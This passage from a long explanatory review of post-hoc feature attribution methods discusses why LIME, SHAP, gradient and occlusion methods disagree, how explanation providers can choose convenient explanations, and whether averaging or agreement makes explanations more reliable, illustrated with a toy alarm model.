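where a is a noisy copy of the case and cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly the output and the feature vary together. A result in statistics, Stein's lemma, states that for normal noise this covariance equals σ² times the average gradient. The σ² cancels, leaving the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad's score.

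A customer who can only query a model could therefore estimate SmoothGrad's scores without any gradients, given enough queries. SmoothGrad needs access to the network to compute gradients, which reduces the number of queries required. But its scores measure only how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, so the access reveals nothing about hidden units.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that both methods give similar explanations for similar inputs, though the guarantee weakens as the black box gets steeper or the noise gets smaller. The proof doesn't cover LIME as people usually run it, because C-LIME drops the distance weights, the limit on the number of features and the division of numerical data into boxes. That division caused the vanishing coefficient that Garreau and von Luxburg found.

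### Methods that remain separate

A method that fits a linear model to the black box in this sense depends only on the function the black box computes, so it must give the same explanation for two networks that compute the same function. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT do not fit a linear model in this sense.

Grad-CAM can break this rule. If the alarm's designer added a hidden unit that always equals 1 and subtracted 1 from the sum before the cap, the output would stay the same for every input, including fractions, but Grad-CAM's value for the case would rise from 2 to 3. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which use special rules to pass scores backwards through a network, can also give different scores to networks that compute the same function.

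Han and colleagues give a different reason for excluding Grad-CAM: they say its maps don't depend on the model. This is hard to reconcile with the sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues, where Grad-CAM's maps changed when the weights were randomized. Grad-CAM's dependence on how the network is built seems a better reason to exclude it.

Proxy and perturbation methods largely overlap, and several gradient methods overlap with them too. Methods that read activations remain separate because they are used to study how the network is built. LIME and probes both fit a linear model, but LIME predicts the black-box model's output from its inputs, while a probe predicts a concept from the network's activations.

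The boundary is less clear for methods that change a network's internals. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers apply perturbations, gradients and linear fits to hidden components as well as to inputs. Activation patching perturbs a component, attribution patching uses gradients, and COAR uses a linear approximation, as LIME does. Neuron Shapley calculates Shapley values for neurons. For the alarm's hidden units, these would be 1/2 for h1, 1/2 for h2 and 0 for h3, correctly showing that h3 is idle.

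Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods differ mainly in perspective. This is true of the calculations, but what the methods are applied to matters a lot in practice, because h3 can't be determined from queries alone.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the black box is simple. They first define the distance between the black box and the linear models:

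d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case loss that any g in G can achieve over all inputs

The theorem is that, however well an explanation fits the black box in one neighbourhood, its worst loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d. That second neighbourhood is made by sampling along the line from the case to the input where the explanation does worst. The loss at that input is at least d because no linear model has a worst-case loss below d.

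If loss is measured as the absolute error, d is 1/3 for the alarm. The best linear model is a/3 + b/3 + 2c/3, which is wrong by 1/3 on several inputs. Occlusion's scores of 0 correspond to a model that always predicts an alarm, which is right for the case and for every copy with one input off, but wrong by 1 when all the inputs are off.

The theorem is less damaging than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood may stretch a long way from the case, and nobody should expect a local explanation to hold there. In practice, the theorem means that people can't sensibly ask for the best explanation until they have decided which changes to the input they care about.

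The exception is a black box that belongs to the proxy's own class. If the black box is linear, d is 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case to test whether a method returns the black box exactly, as a good method should. They call this model recovery.

Han and colleagues tested this on a linear regression trained on the life-expectancy data. SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients recovered the regression's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients or C-LIME for continuous data, or a modified version of a method that multiplies by the input, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary data.

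It seems too harsh to treat weights multiplied by feature values as a failure. Suppose a model values a home at £2,000 per square metre plus £10,000 per bedroom, and the home has 80 square metres and three bedrooms. Bedrooms have the larger weight, at £10,000 to £2,000, but area has the larger product, at £160,000 to £30,000. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that in a linear model the weight is the effect of a small change, while the product is the effect of setting the feature to zero. A buyer planning an extension may want the weight, while one asking why the home costs so much probably wants the product.

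Switching features off can miss real effects in other models, though. If the output is sin(πx) and x is 1, setting x to 0 leaves the output at 0. Occlusion would give the feature a score of 0, even though a small change to x changes the output.

Han and colleagues also found that feature attribution methods can do better on tests that make the same kind of change as they do. They changed the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely affect the output if the ranking is good. The five methods that return multiplied weights did best when they set these features to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when they added noise.

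### How often the methods disagree

The main evidence on disagreement in practice comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and paid little attention to differences in the raw scores, which they considered incomparable.

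Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top k features of two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that both explanations include.
- Rank agreement also requires the features to be in the same positions.
- Sign agreement requires the same features with the same signs.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same features, positions and signs.

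The other two compare the order of any chosen set of features. Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, Vanilla Gradients, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their tabular data were COMPAS records for 4,937 defendants, with seven features each, and 1,000 German credit applications, with 20 features each. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees on each dataset, and used the gradient methods only on the logistic regression and the neural network. They also explained the predictions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and a recurrent network that sorts news articles by topic.

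For the neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but this measure overstates agreement here. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features, so any two sets had to share at least three, and the lowest possible score was 0.6.

Disagreement was worse for text, where rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, agreement depended heavily on the methods compared. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

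The scheme that Han and colleagues published later explains much of this pattern. On the tabular data, Vanilla Gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The scheme predicts this because the first pair gives weights and the second gives weights multiplied by inputs. Random variation probably explains little of the disagreement, since Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the scores settled or used more than the usual number.

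They then showed 25 people, from universities and companies, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%.

Their reasons were often unrelated to the model. About a third of the time they preferred a method for its theory or publication date, and about as often they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Another 23% thought that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data. Relying on intuition is particularly risky, because an explanation that reveals a biased model may be the one that looks wrong.

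Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide and two used measures such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### What later studies add

The 2022 study used models that are small by current standards, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to modern language models. Later work supports the general finding and explains its causes better. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to two sources. One is interaction between features, which methods can credit fully, partly or not at all. The other is dependence between features in the data, which matters when a method replaces missing values with plausible ones.

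They illustrate both with this model:

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the effect of X₁ alone averages out to zero, although X₁ matters a great deal once X₂ is known. X₄ depends on X₃ in the data, so a method that fills gaps with plausible values gives X₄ some credit for X₃'s effect, just as the unconnected light got some of the credit for the alarm's button.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two methods remove features in the same way but credit interactions differently, they disagree only because of interactions. Their remedy, GRANITE, divides the inputs into regions where the methods agree. In a region where X₂ is always 1, for instance, every method gives X₁ an effect of 3X₁.

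For the alarm, one suitable region contains all the inputs with the button on. The output there is always 1, so every method scores both sensors 0. Another contains all the inputs with both sensors on, where every method scores the button 0. The case being explained belongs to both regions. GRANITE can therefore make the methods agree, but the choice of region then becomes part of the explanation, and a different choice may give different scores.

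If interactions are the only source of disagreement between methods, then disagreement is evidence that the model contains interactions. For example, the button scores 1 if it is the only input to come on and 0 if it is the only one to go off, and the difference shows that something else can also trigger the alarm. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore goes too far in claiming that disagreement between methods built on different choices reflects those choices and not the model.

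Other studies found that explanations vary even within one type of method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines how the choice of perturbation affects attributions in flood detection from radar images. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different models and finds that accurate models can make the same predictions but get different explanations. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability doesn't depend on the model alone. It cites a study of chest X-rays in which XRAI, a heatmap method, gave the most repeatable results on one network but performed differently on another.

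Developers can also reduce disagreement by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different methods give more similar explanations, with the developer choosing how much weight to give this similarity. This may make a new model easier to explain, but it can't settle a disagreement about a model already in use.

### Different questions and real errors

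Two explanations can conflict even when both are exactly correct, because they may measure different things. In the alarm example, the button scores 1 if we measure its effect alone, 0 if we measure the effect of removing it, and 2/3 if we average its contribution over all orders in which the inputs can be added.

Two methods can even give the same feature opposite signs and both be right. Suppose a risk score is 3x − x², where x is the number of loans a person has. At x = 2 the score is 2, compared with 0 for someone with no loans, so a method that measures the effect of removing the loans gives them a positive sign. But the gradient there is −1, meaning the score falls if x rises slightly, so a method that uses the gradient gives them a negative one. A data scientist in the study by Krishna and colleagues would reasonably call this a clear disagreement.

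An explanation is in error when it gives the wrong answer to the question its method is meant to answer. For example, LIME scores can vary between runs because there are too few samples, and guided backpropagation's heatmaps failed the sanity checks.

Readers can also make this error. Sensor b's weight of 0.25 in the alarm's linear proxy is an average over all inputs, but they might take it to mean that switching b off in this case would reduce the output by 0.25.

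Measures of agreement can't separate these situations, because they compare explanations only with each other. Before deciding which explanation to trust, a user should write down what each score predicts. Both may be right if the predictions concern different changes, but if they concern the same change, querying the model will show which is wrong.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

An engineer looking for a fault can benefit from several correct explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that having several is a serious problem when the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan wants its decision to stand, while the applicant may want to challenge it. If the bank supplies the explanation, it can choose the one that suits it best.

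The bank doesn't have to lie or tamper with a method. It can choose the method, its settings, the data used for comparison and, before any of these, the model itself. Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom this gives:

- On the German credit data, a common black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
- On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched.
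- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees also worked for logistic regression.
- In an artificial example, changing the comparison data moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

The alarm example shows the same problem on a small scale. Suppose a landlord charges tenants for false alarms, and both sensors are faulty. If a tenant presses the button, the landlord can truthfully say that the button alone was enough to sound the alarm, and the tenant can truthfully reply that the alarm would have sounded anyway.

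Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. Even a basic check of an explanation requires queries to the model, and an examiner who can make queries can look for discrimination without the explanation. This argument is strong for regulators but less helpful to an individual applicant, who usually can't query the model.

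The paper also claims that a complicated black box has no unique true reason for a decision. This is plausible for a question as vague as "why did this happen?", but narrower questions have definite answers. For example, a single query can show whether the alarm would have sounded without the button. A regulator could therefore limit the bank's freedom by specifying the question, the change to make and the comparison data.

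*ExpProof* (2025) proposes a technical safeguard. The provider first commits to a model cryptographically, so it cannot use different models for different people. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the model, that it calculated the explanation correctly with an algorithm fixed in advance. This would stop a bank from switching explanation methods after seeing an application. But someone still has to choose the algorithm, and the bank can still choose a model that produces convenient explanations.

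Bordt and von Luxburg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, have since helped develop a more general criticism. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a recipient can learn anything from an explanation about the model's other predictions. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the original output left open.

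If the recipient knows only that the black box is differentiable, meaning that it has a gradient everywhere, then the gradient at one point is uninformative, because the function could bend just beyond that point and take any values on a finite set of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative if the recipient also knows limits on its size and on how fast it can change. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a known maximum depth.

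These results cover every function in a class, including very strange ones, and a trained model may behave much better. But an applicant can't tell from the explanation alone whether it does. In reply to the earlier paper, Günther and colleagues suggest supplying extra information, such as how stable the model is near the applicant's case. The applicant would still need a reason to believe that information.

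Even a reliable explanation may not help someone challenge a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse, in which a person accepts the decision as correct and wants to know how to get a different one. If a rejected loan applicant learns that an extra £10,000 of income would have secured the loan, that helps with recourse but doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that if an employee makes the final decision with the model's advice, the applicant also needs to know how the employee used that advice, which an explanation of the model can't show.

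## Does agreement or averaging make an explanation more reliable?

When two methods give the same answer, people naturally trust it more. In a classic defence of this instinct, the biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". He was writing about simplified models of animal populations. Each makes some false assumptions, but if several models with different false assumptions lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one assumption. Philosophers call this robustness, and Schuster and Boge apply the idea to explanations of neural networks.

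The argument depends heavily on the methods' errors being independent. Suppose that three methods each name the most important of ten features, and that each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong features, all three agree in about 34% of cases, and only about one in 1,000 of those unanimous answers is wrong. Now suppose that a shared fault leads all three to the same wrong feature in one case out of ten, and that they otherwise behave as before. About a quarter of the unanimous answers are then wrong, so even a fairly rare shared fault removes most of the benefit of agreement.

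### Agreement as a reason to trust opaque models

*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) uses robustness to defend scientists who rely on opaque models. It replies to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that researchers can't take responsibility for classifications made by a model whose criteria they can't describe. Peters answers that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on a scan and cite years of training and a good record, but can't show that nothing else influenced the diagnosis. Peters argues that if these reasons are good enough to support a person's diagnosis, similar ones should be good enough to support a classification by a model with post-hoc explanations.

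Peters accepts that no single explanation method is foolproof and lists six kinds of check. One is to compare methods and see whether LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM all highlight similar features, in which case developers can be more confident in those features. Others are to mask the highlighted features and see whether performance falls, to test counterfactual inputs, and to add noise and see whether the explanation stays the same.

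These checks are a reasonable answer to the demand for complete transparency, which human experts couldn't meet either, but they differ a lot in strength. Masking a feature tests the model itself, while comparing LIME with SHAP only tests one explanation against another. Peters gives no figures for how often features highlighted by several methods affect the model's output.

### Four conditions for a robust explanation

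Schuster and Boge try to state exactly what agreement should involve. They set two conditions for a pair of methods and two for each method by itself. In slightly simplified notation, z and z* are two cases, each consisting of an input and its output, and E(z) is a method's explanation of z:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Two methods agree on the same case | d(E₁(z), φ(E₂(z))) < ε |
| Two methods differ on different cases | if d′(z, z*) > γ, then d(E₁(z), φ(E₂(z*))) > ε′ |
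| One method is stable | if d′(z, z*) < α, then d(E(z), E(z*)) < δ |
| One method discriminates | if d′(z, z*) > β, then d(E(z), E(z*)) > δ′ |

The function d measures the distance between two explanations, and d′ the distance between two cases. The function φ converts one method's output into the form of the other's, for instance by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. The Greek letters on the right of each inequality are tolerances, which the user must choose to suit the context. Global versions of the conditions compare whole models instead of cases.

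The conditions about different cases are meant to catch methods that agree regardless of the input. For example, two methods that always highlighted the centre of a photograph would agree perfectly but explain nothing. Different cases can still correctly have the same explanation, as when a bank refuses two very different applicants because of low income. Schuster and Boge therefore offer a weaker version, which requires only a small probability that two very different cases get similar explanations.

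They recommend testing each method by itself before comparing it with others. Several known failures fit their scheme. A method that produces nearly identical heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" fails to discriminate between outputs. Guided backpropagation fails to discriminate between models, because its heatmaps barely change when a model's weights are randomized. Schuster and Boge extend this second criticism to most heatmap methods, which goes too far, since plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test.

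When the conditions are applied to the alarm, the result depends heavily on the tolerances. With all three inputs on, occlusion scores the button 0. With sensor b off, the alarm still sounds, but occlusion scores the button 1. Both scores are correct, because the sensors can replace the button only when both are on. A strict stability requirement would penalise occlusion because a small change to the input produces a very different explanation, even though the way the alarm depends on its inputs has really changed.

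Shapley values have the opposite problem. They give this alarm the same scores as the one that needs the button and at least one sensor, although the two alarms respond differently to two of the eight inputs. This counts as a failure to discriminate only if two models that differ this much must have different explanations.

Schuster and Boge concede that consistency doesn't ensure correctness. Their study is purely conceptual, and the cases they cite show only that explanations that fail the four conditions are untrustworthy. Nobody has yet measured how much more often explanations that meet all four are correct. The conditions are therefore more useful for rejecting explanations than for accepting them.

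### Are the methods independent witnesses?

Schuster and Boge also require that the methods have the same goal, which rules out comparing a local explanation with a global one. This is sensible, but it makes independence harder to achieve, because methods with exactly the same goal often share most of their techniques.

Han and colleagues proved that many popular methods fit a linear model to the black box, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement between SmoothGrad and C-LIME, for instance, mainly confirms that both used enough samples. A grey patch that confuses an image classifier can mislead both LIME and KernelSHAP, and they may well agree on the wrong explanation.

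Attribution methods can agree perfectly and still fail to predict the direction of a feature's effect, so comparing them with each other may not reveal the problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of changing those features inside the model. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method gave identical results for a linear probe. Their scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects but about −0.05 with the direction, which is no better than guessing. The probe's plain weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction.

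The models can also contribute to misleading agreement. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on models that detect poultry disease from sound, warns that constant background noise may appear in many explanations and so look like a robust finding. If the model does use the noise, the methods are right to highlight it, and their agreement exposes a faulty model. The agreement is then misleading only if someone takes it as evidence about the disease. *AGRI-Fidelity* also points out that most measures of agreement don't check whether methods agree more often than they would by chance, which matters a great deal when there are few features to choose from.

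Agreement between explanation methods is better evidence when the methods have different access to the model. A badly chosen mask can distort LIME's explanation but not Grad-CAM's, because Grad-CAM doesn't use one. The two could still share other faults. For example, neither shows how two parts of an image jointly affect the model's output.

### Do explanations justify the output after the fact?

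Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, propose that many methods might share a fault they call explanatory inversion. A method with this fault works backwards from the output and highlights features associated with it, whether or not those features produced it. They tested SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients on artificial tables, images and text, and occlusion on only the tables and images.

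Their inversion score combines two measures:

inversion score = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when that feature changes. F is meant to measure faithfulness. It is the average change in the output when each feature is masked, with each feature weighted by its attribution:

F = Σ_j a_j |f(x) − f(x without feature j)| / Σ_j |a_j|

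A score of 0 means no inversion and 1 means complete inversion. Tan and colleagues then repeated the test with a misleading feature that was not used in training. In the images, for instance, they added a bright pixel to the top-left corner of every square but not to the circles. The models had learned to tell the shapes apart without this pixel, so a good explanation should give it no importance.

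| Data | Inversion score | With the misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 0.22–0.28 | 0.38–0.45 |
| Images | 0.44–0.54 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Text | 0.58–0.62 | 0.59–0.71 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that all the methods suffer from inversion, but a score above 0 is poor evidence of that. In the alarm's case, switching off any one input changes nothing because there is a backup route, so F is 0 and the inversion score is at least 0.71 even for correctly calculated Shapley values. Penalising a high R is also strange, because an explanation of a model's output should change when the output does. An explanation that never changed would fail the sanity checks. In one sentence, Tan and colleagues describe a high R as a sign of less inversion, although it raises the inversion score in their formula.

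The rise after they added the misleading feature is more interesting, but it has two possible causes. The explanations may have assigned importance to a feature that the model didn't use, or the model may have responded to an input unlike anything in its training data. The second is quite plausible because occlusion's inversion score also rose, from 0.46 to 0.58 on images, even though occlusion can't assign importance to a feature whose removal has no effect.

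The tables allow a more direct test, because Tan and colleagues knew which two of the six features determined the correct answer. The similarity between the attributions and the correct features fell from 86–91% to 81–87% after they added the misleading feature, and it fell for every combination of model and method. The drop is modest, and the correct features describe the data rather than what the models had learned. But because the similarity fell for all the methods, comparing them with one another might not have revealed the change.

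Tan and colleagues' remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, is close to Schuster and Boge's stability condition. It makes small changes to the input that leave the output the same, and reduces the score of any feature whose attribution moves a lot:

new score = old score / (1 + λ × average movement)

The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. The remedy lowered the inversion score in every test. However, it reduced the rise caused by the misleading feature by an average of only 1.8 percentage points, and for LIME with a random forest the rise got bigger.

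### How to pool several explanations

Researchers can combine the scores from several methods instead of checking whether the methods agree. The scores first need a common scale, because a SHAP value and a gradient may be in different units. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, discard negative scores from their photograph heatmaps and rescale each map so that its pixel values add up to 1. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, drop the signs and divide by the largest score. *MESD* (2026) keeps the signs and divides by the sum of the absolute scores.

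The way scores are rescaled before averaging can change how features rank. Suppose one method gives four features the scores 5, 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0, 1, 1 and 1. If each set is rescaled to add up to 1, the first two features average 0.42 and 0.25, so the first feature ranks higher. If each set is rescaled so that its largest score is 1, they average 0.5 and 0.6, so the second feature ranks higher. Dropping the signs is riskier, because two methods that give a feature opposite signs then appear to agree.

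Some sets of scores, such as occlusion's three zeros for the alarm, can't be rescaled at all.

The simplest way to pool the rescaled scores is to take their mean. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) also considers the median and methods that combine rankings like votes. The median is less affected by a single extreme score. If three explanation methods score a feature 0.2, 0.25 and 0.9, the mean is 0.45 but the median is 0.25. However, if two of the three methods share a fault, the median will reflect it.

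### Which errors cancel?

Rieger and Hansen justify the mean by assuming that each case has one true explanation. Basic algebra then gives

average squared error of the methods = squared error of their mean + average squared distance from the mean

Since the last term can't be negative, the mean is at least as accurate as a typical method. Suppose that a feature's true score is 0.5:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Mean | Error of the mean |
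|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in opposite directions | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Errors in the same direction | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the first row the errors cancel. In the second, the mean has a squared error of 0.04, which is lower than the two methods' average of 0.05 but higher than Method 2's 0.01. So a user who knew which method was best would do better to use it alone. Bhatt and colleagues prove a similar bound and conclude that pooling does better than using one method, but this is true only if that method is picked at random.

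Adding more methods doesn't remove a shared error. If every method has the same shared error s, plus an independent error with variance σ², the mean of k methods has an expected squared error of

s² + σ²/k

If s and σ are both 0.2, this is 0.08 for one method, 0.05 for four and just over 0.04 for a hundred. Adding more methods cannot bring it below 0.04.

A bigger problem is that averaging assumes there is one true explanation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that some cases have more than one correct feature-based explanation, because Shapley values and the smallest sufficient set of inputs are answers to different questions. The alarm button has three correct scores, 1, 0 and 2/3, each for a different question. Their mean, 5/9, is not the answer to any of these questions. In such cases, averaging discards the information in the differences between methods.

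*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, met the same difficulty. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them quite differently, and LIME's top feature came eleventh under SHAP. The paper argues that an average of the two rankings would reflect only how the scores were rescaled, not a real consensus.

### What studies of pooling found

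Rieger and Hansen tested the mean of several methods' explanations on five image classifiers. They removed parts of each photograph in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's output fell. They also tried a version that divides each pixel's mean by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, which gives less weight to pixels the methods disagree about. This version beat every individual method on all five classifiers, by 0.1 to 3.4 points on scores of around 80. On small images of handwritten digits, combining explanations only matched the best individual methods.

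One of the averaged methods was guided backpropagation, whose output barely depends on what a network has learned. It was still the best single method on one of the five classifiers. A method can therefore score well on this test despite serious faults, and averaging can carry those faults into the combined explanation.

There is better evidence that pooling resists manipulation. An attacker can imperceptibly alter an image so that its heatmap resembles a target heatmap from another image, without changing the classifier's output. Rieger and Hansen found that attacks on one method transferred poorly to others. Even when the attacker knew which three methods were averaged, the attack had less effect on the mean, raising its correlation with the target heatmap by 0.54, compared with 0.74–0.82 for single methods. This makes sense because the attacker has to mislead several methods at once, but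 the effect was still considerable.

Decker and colleagues replaced the plain mean with a weighted one and chose new weights for every image. One version minimises infidelity, a measure that compares the scores with the effects of masking:

infidelity = average of (total score of the masked region − fall in output when it is masked)²

They masked random regions by blurring them, chose the weights using 50 such masks, and tested the result on 200 new ones. Lower figures are better:

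| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain mean was worse than the best single method on every network, which is consistent with the algebra but less favourable than Rieger and Hansen's result. The mean may still be a sensible choice when the best method isn't known in advance, since SmoothGrad was best on three of these networks and Grad-CAM on two. The optimised weights were better throughout, but the weight for a given method often covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1 across images, so no single set of weights was best for all of them.

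Pooling different kinds of methods helped a little. On ResNet18, Decker and colleagues measured an infidelity of 2.82 when they pooled three gradient methods, 2.92 for three perturbation methods and 2.76 for all six. In another test, adding a third method to the first two reduced infidelity from 2.69 to 2.46, but adding four more reduced it only to 2.43. An error shared by the methods would produce this pattern, although the later methods may have been less useful. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness common to all the methods could compromise the pooled result.

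Optimised weights are also only as good as the measure they are optimised for. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, when Decker and colleagues removed the top 10% of pixels and measured the fall in the classifier's confidence, the weights chosen for low infidelity did worse than guided backpropagation alone. Weights chosen for both infidelity and stability did better than either.

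Aiming for stability alone is risky, because an explanation that ignored the model entirely would be perfectly stable. Guided backpropagation was the most stable single method on three of the five networks in Decker and colleagues' stability test. *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez, 2023) also presents more consistent explanations as the main success of its pooling formula, which accounts for each model's accuracy and confidence. Consistency is a weak test of pooling, since averaging tends to smooth out differences whether or not it brings the result closer to the truth.

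Averaging can also make an explanation harder to read. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one method gives two features scores of −1 and 0, and another gives them scores of 0 and 1. Each explanation credits only one feature, but their mean, −0.5 and 0.5, credits both. Bhatt and colleagues propose searching between the original explanations and their mean for a simpler compromise.

Some researchers average explanations across cases or models instead of methods. Bhatt and colleagues averaged the Shapley values of similar cases, giving closer ones more weight. On data from intensive-care patients, this reduced the average difference between neighbouring explanations from 0.47 to 0.31. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) analyses averages over many models trained for the same task. If two features carry the same information, one model may rely on the first and another on the second.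 Averaging over enough models gives a stable result in which both features have equal importance. This helps show which information the task requires, but it's a poor explanation of a particular model, such as the one that refused someone a loan, because that model may use only one of the two features.

### How people check explanations in practice

A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning includes a survey of what people actually do. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used post-hoc explanations. About 71% worked in universities. They could choose more than one answer to the question of how they had checked that the explanations were correct:

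| Check | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% | 13 |
| Used a quantitative measure | 35.3% | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% | 4 |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched expectations | 14.7% | 5 |
| Did not check, and were not sure they were correct | 8.8% | 3 |

The last two rows add up to 23.5% who didn't check. As difficulties, 44.1% reported not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% reported not knowing which method to choose. Even so, 76.5% said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer.

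The survey's answer options didn't include comparing several methods, so we can't tell from it how many people rely on agreement between them. But the most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, is also a form of agreement, and it has the same weakness as relying on intuition. For example, a correct explanation of the classifier that recognised snow would look wrong to an expert on wolves.

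## How can the three families be joined in one account?

Comparing explanations or averaging their scores treats the methods as competing answers to the same question. Researchers have proposed three other ways to combine methods: using each one to answer a different question, building two into a single algorithm, and using each method's result to choose what the next one tests.

### A separate method for each question

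Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that people who ask for "an explanation" want quite different things. Yao sorts explanations by what a person could change after hearing them. This draws on Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or the probability of Y. The result is four kinds of explanation:

| | A particular case | In general |
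|---|---|---|
| About the model | Diagnostic: what produced this output? | Expectation: how can we expect the model to behave? |
| About people | Explication: does this person understand the output? | Role: is this model suitable for this job? |

Yao compares this to a wrong prescription. Investigating that one case can show whether the doctor's instruments failed, but finding out whether the person was entitled to prescribe at all requires checking their qualifications, and neither answer can replace the other.

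Yao puts LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps (heatmaps of the important pixels) together under "diagnostic" instead of giving each family of methods its own question, so the scheme doesn't help when two of them conflict. It is more useful for showing what all of them leave out. Yao compares them to an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators need the recorder after a crash, but they also have to examine the crew, the maintenance and the operating rules.

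Narrower questions would separate the methods better. For instance, the alarm's three different scores for the button stop conflicting once each is paired with the question it answers. But correct answers listed separately don't explain how the alarm works. When all three inputs are on, the linear proxy gives the button the largest weight, occlusion gives every input 0, and the activations show three active units. A reader would still have to work out how these results fit together.

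### Two methods in one algorithm

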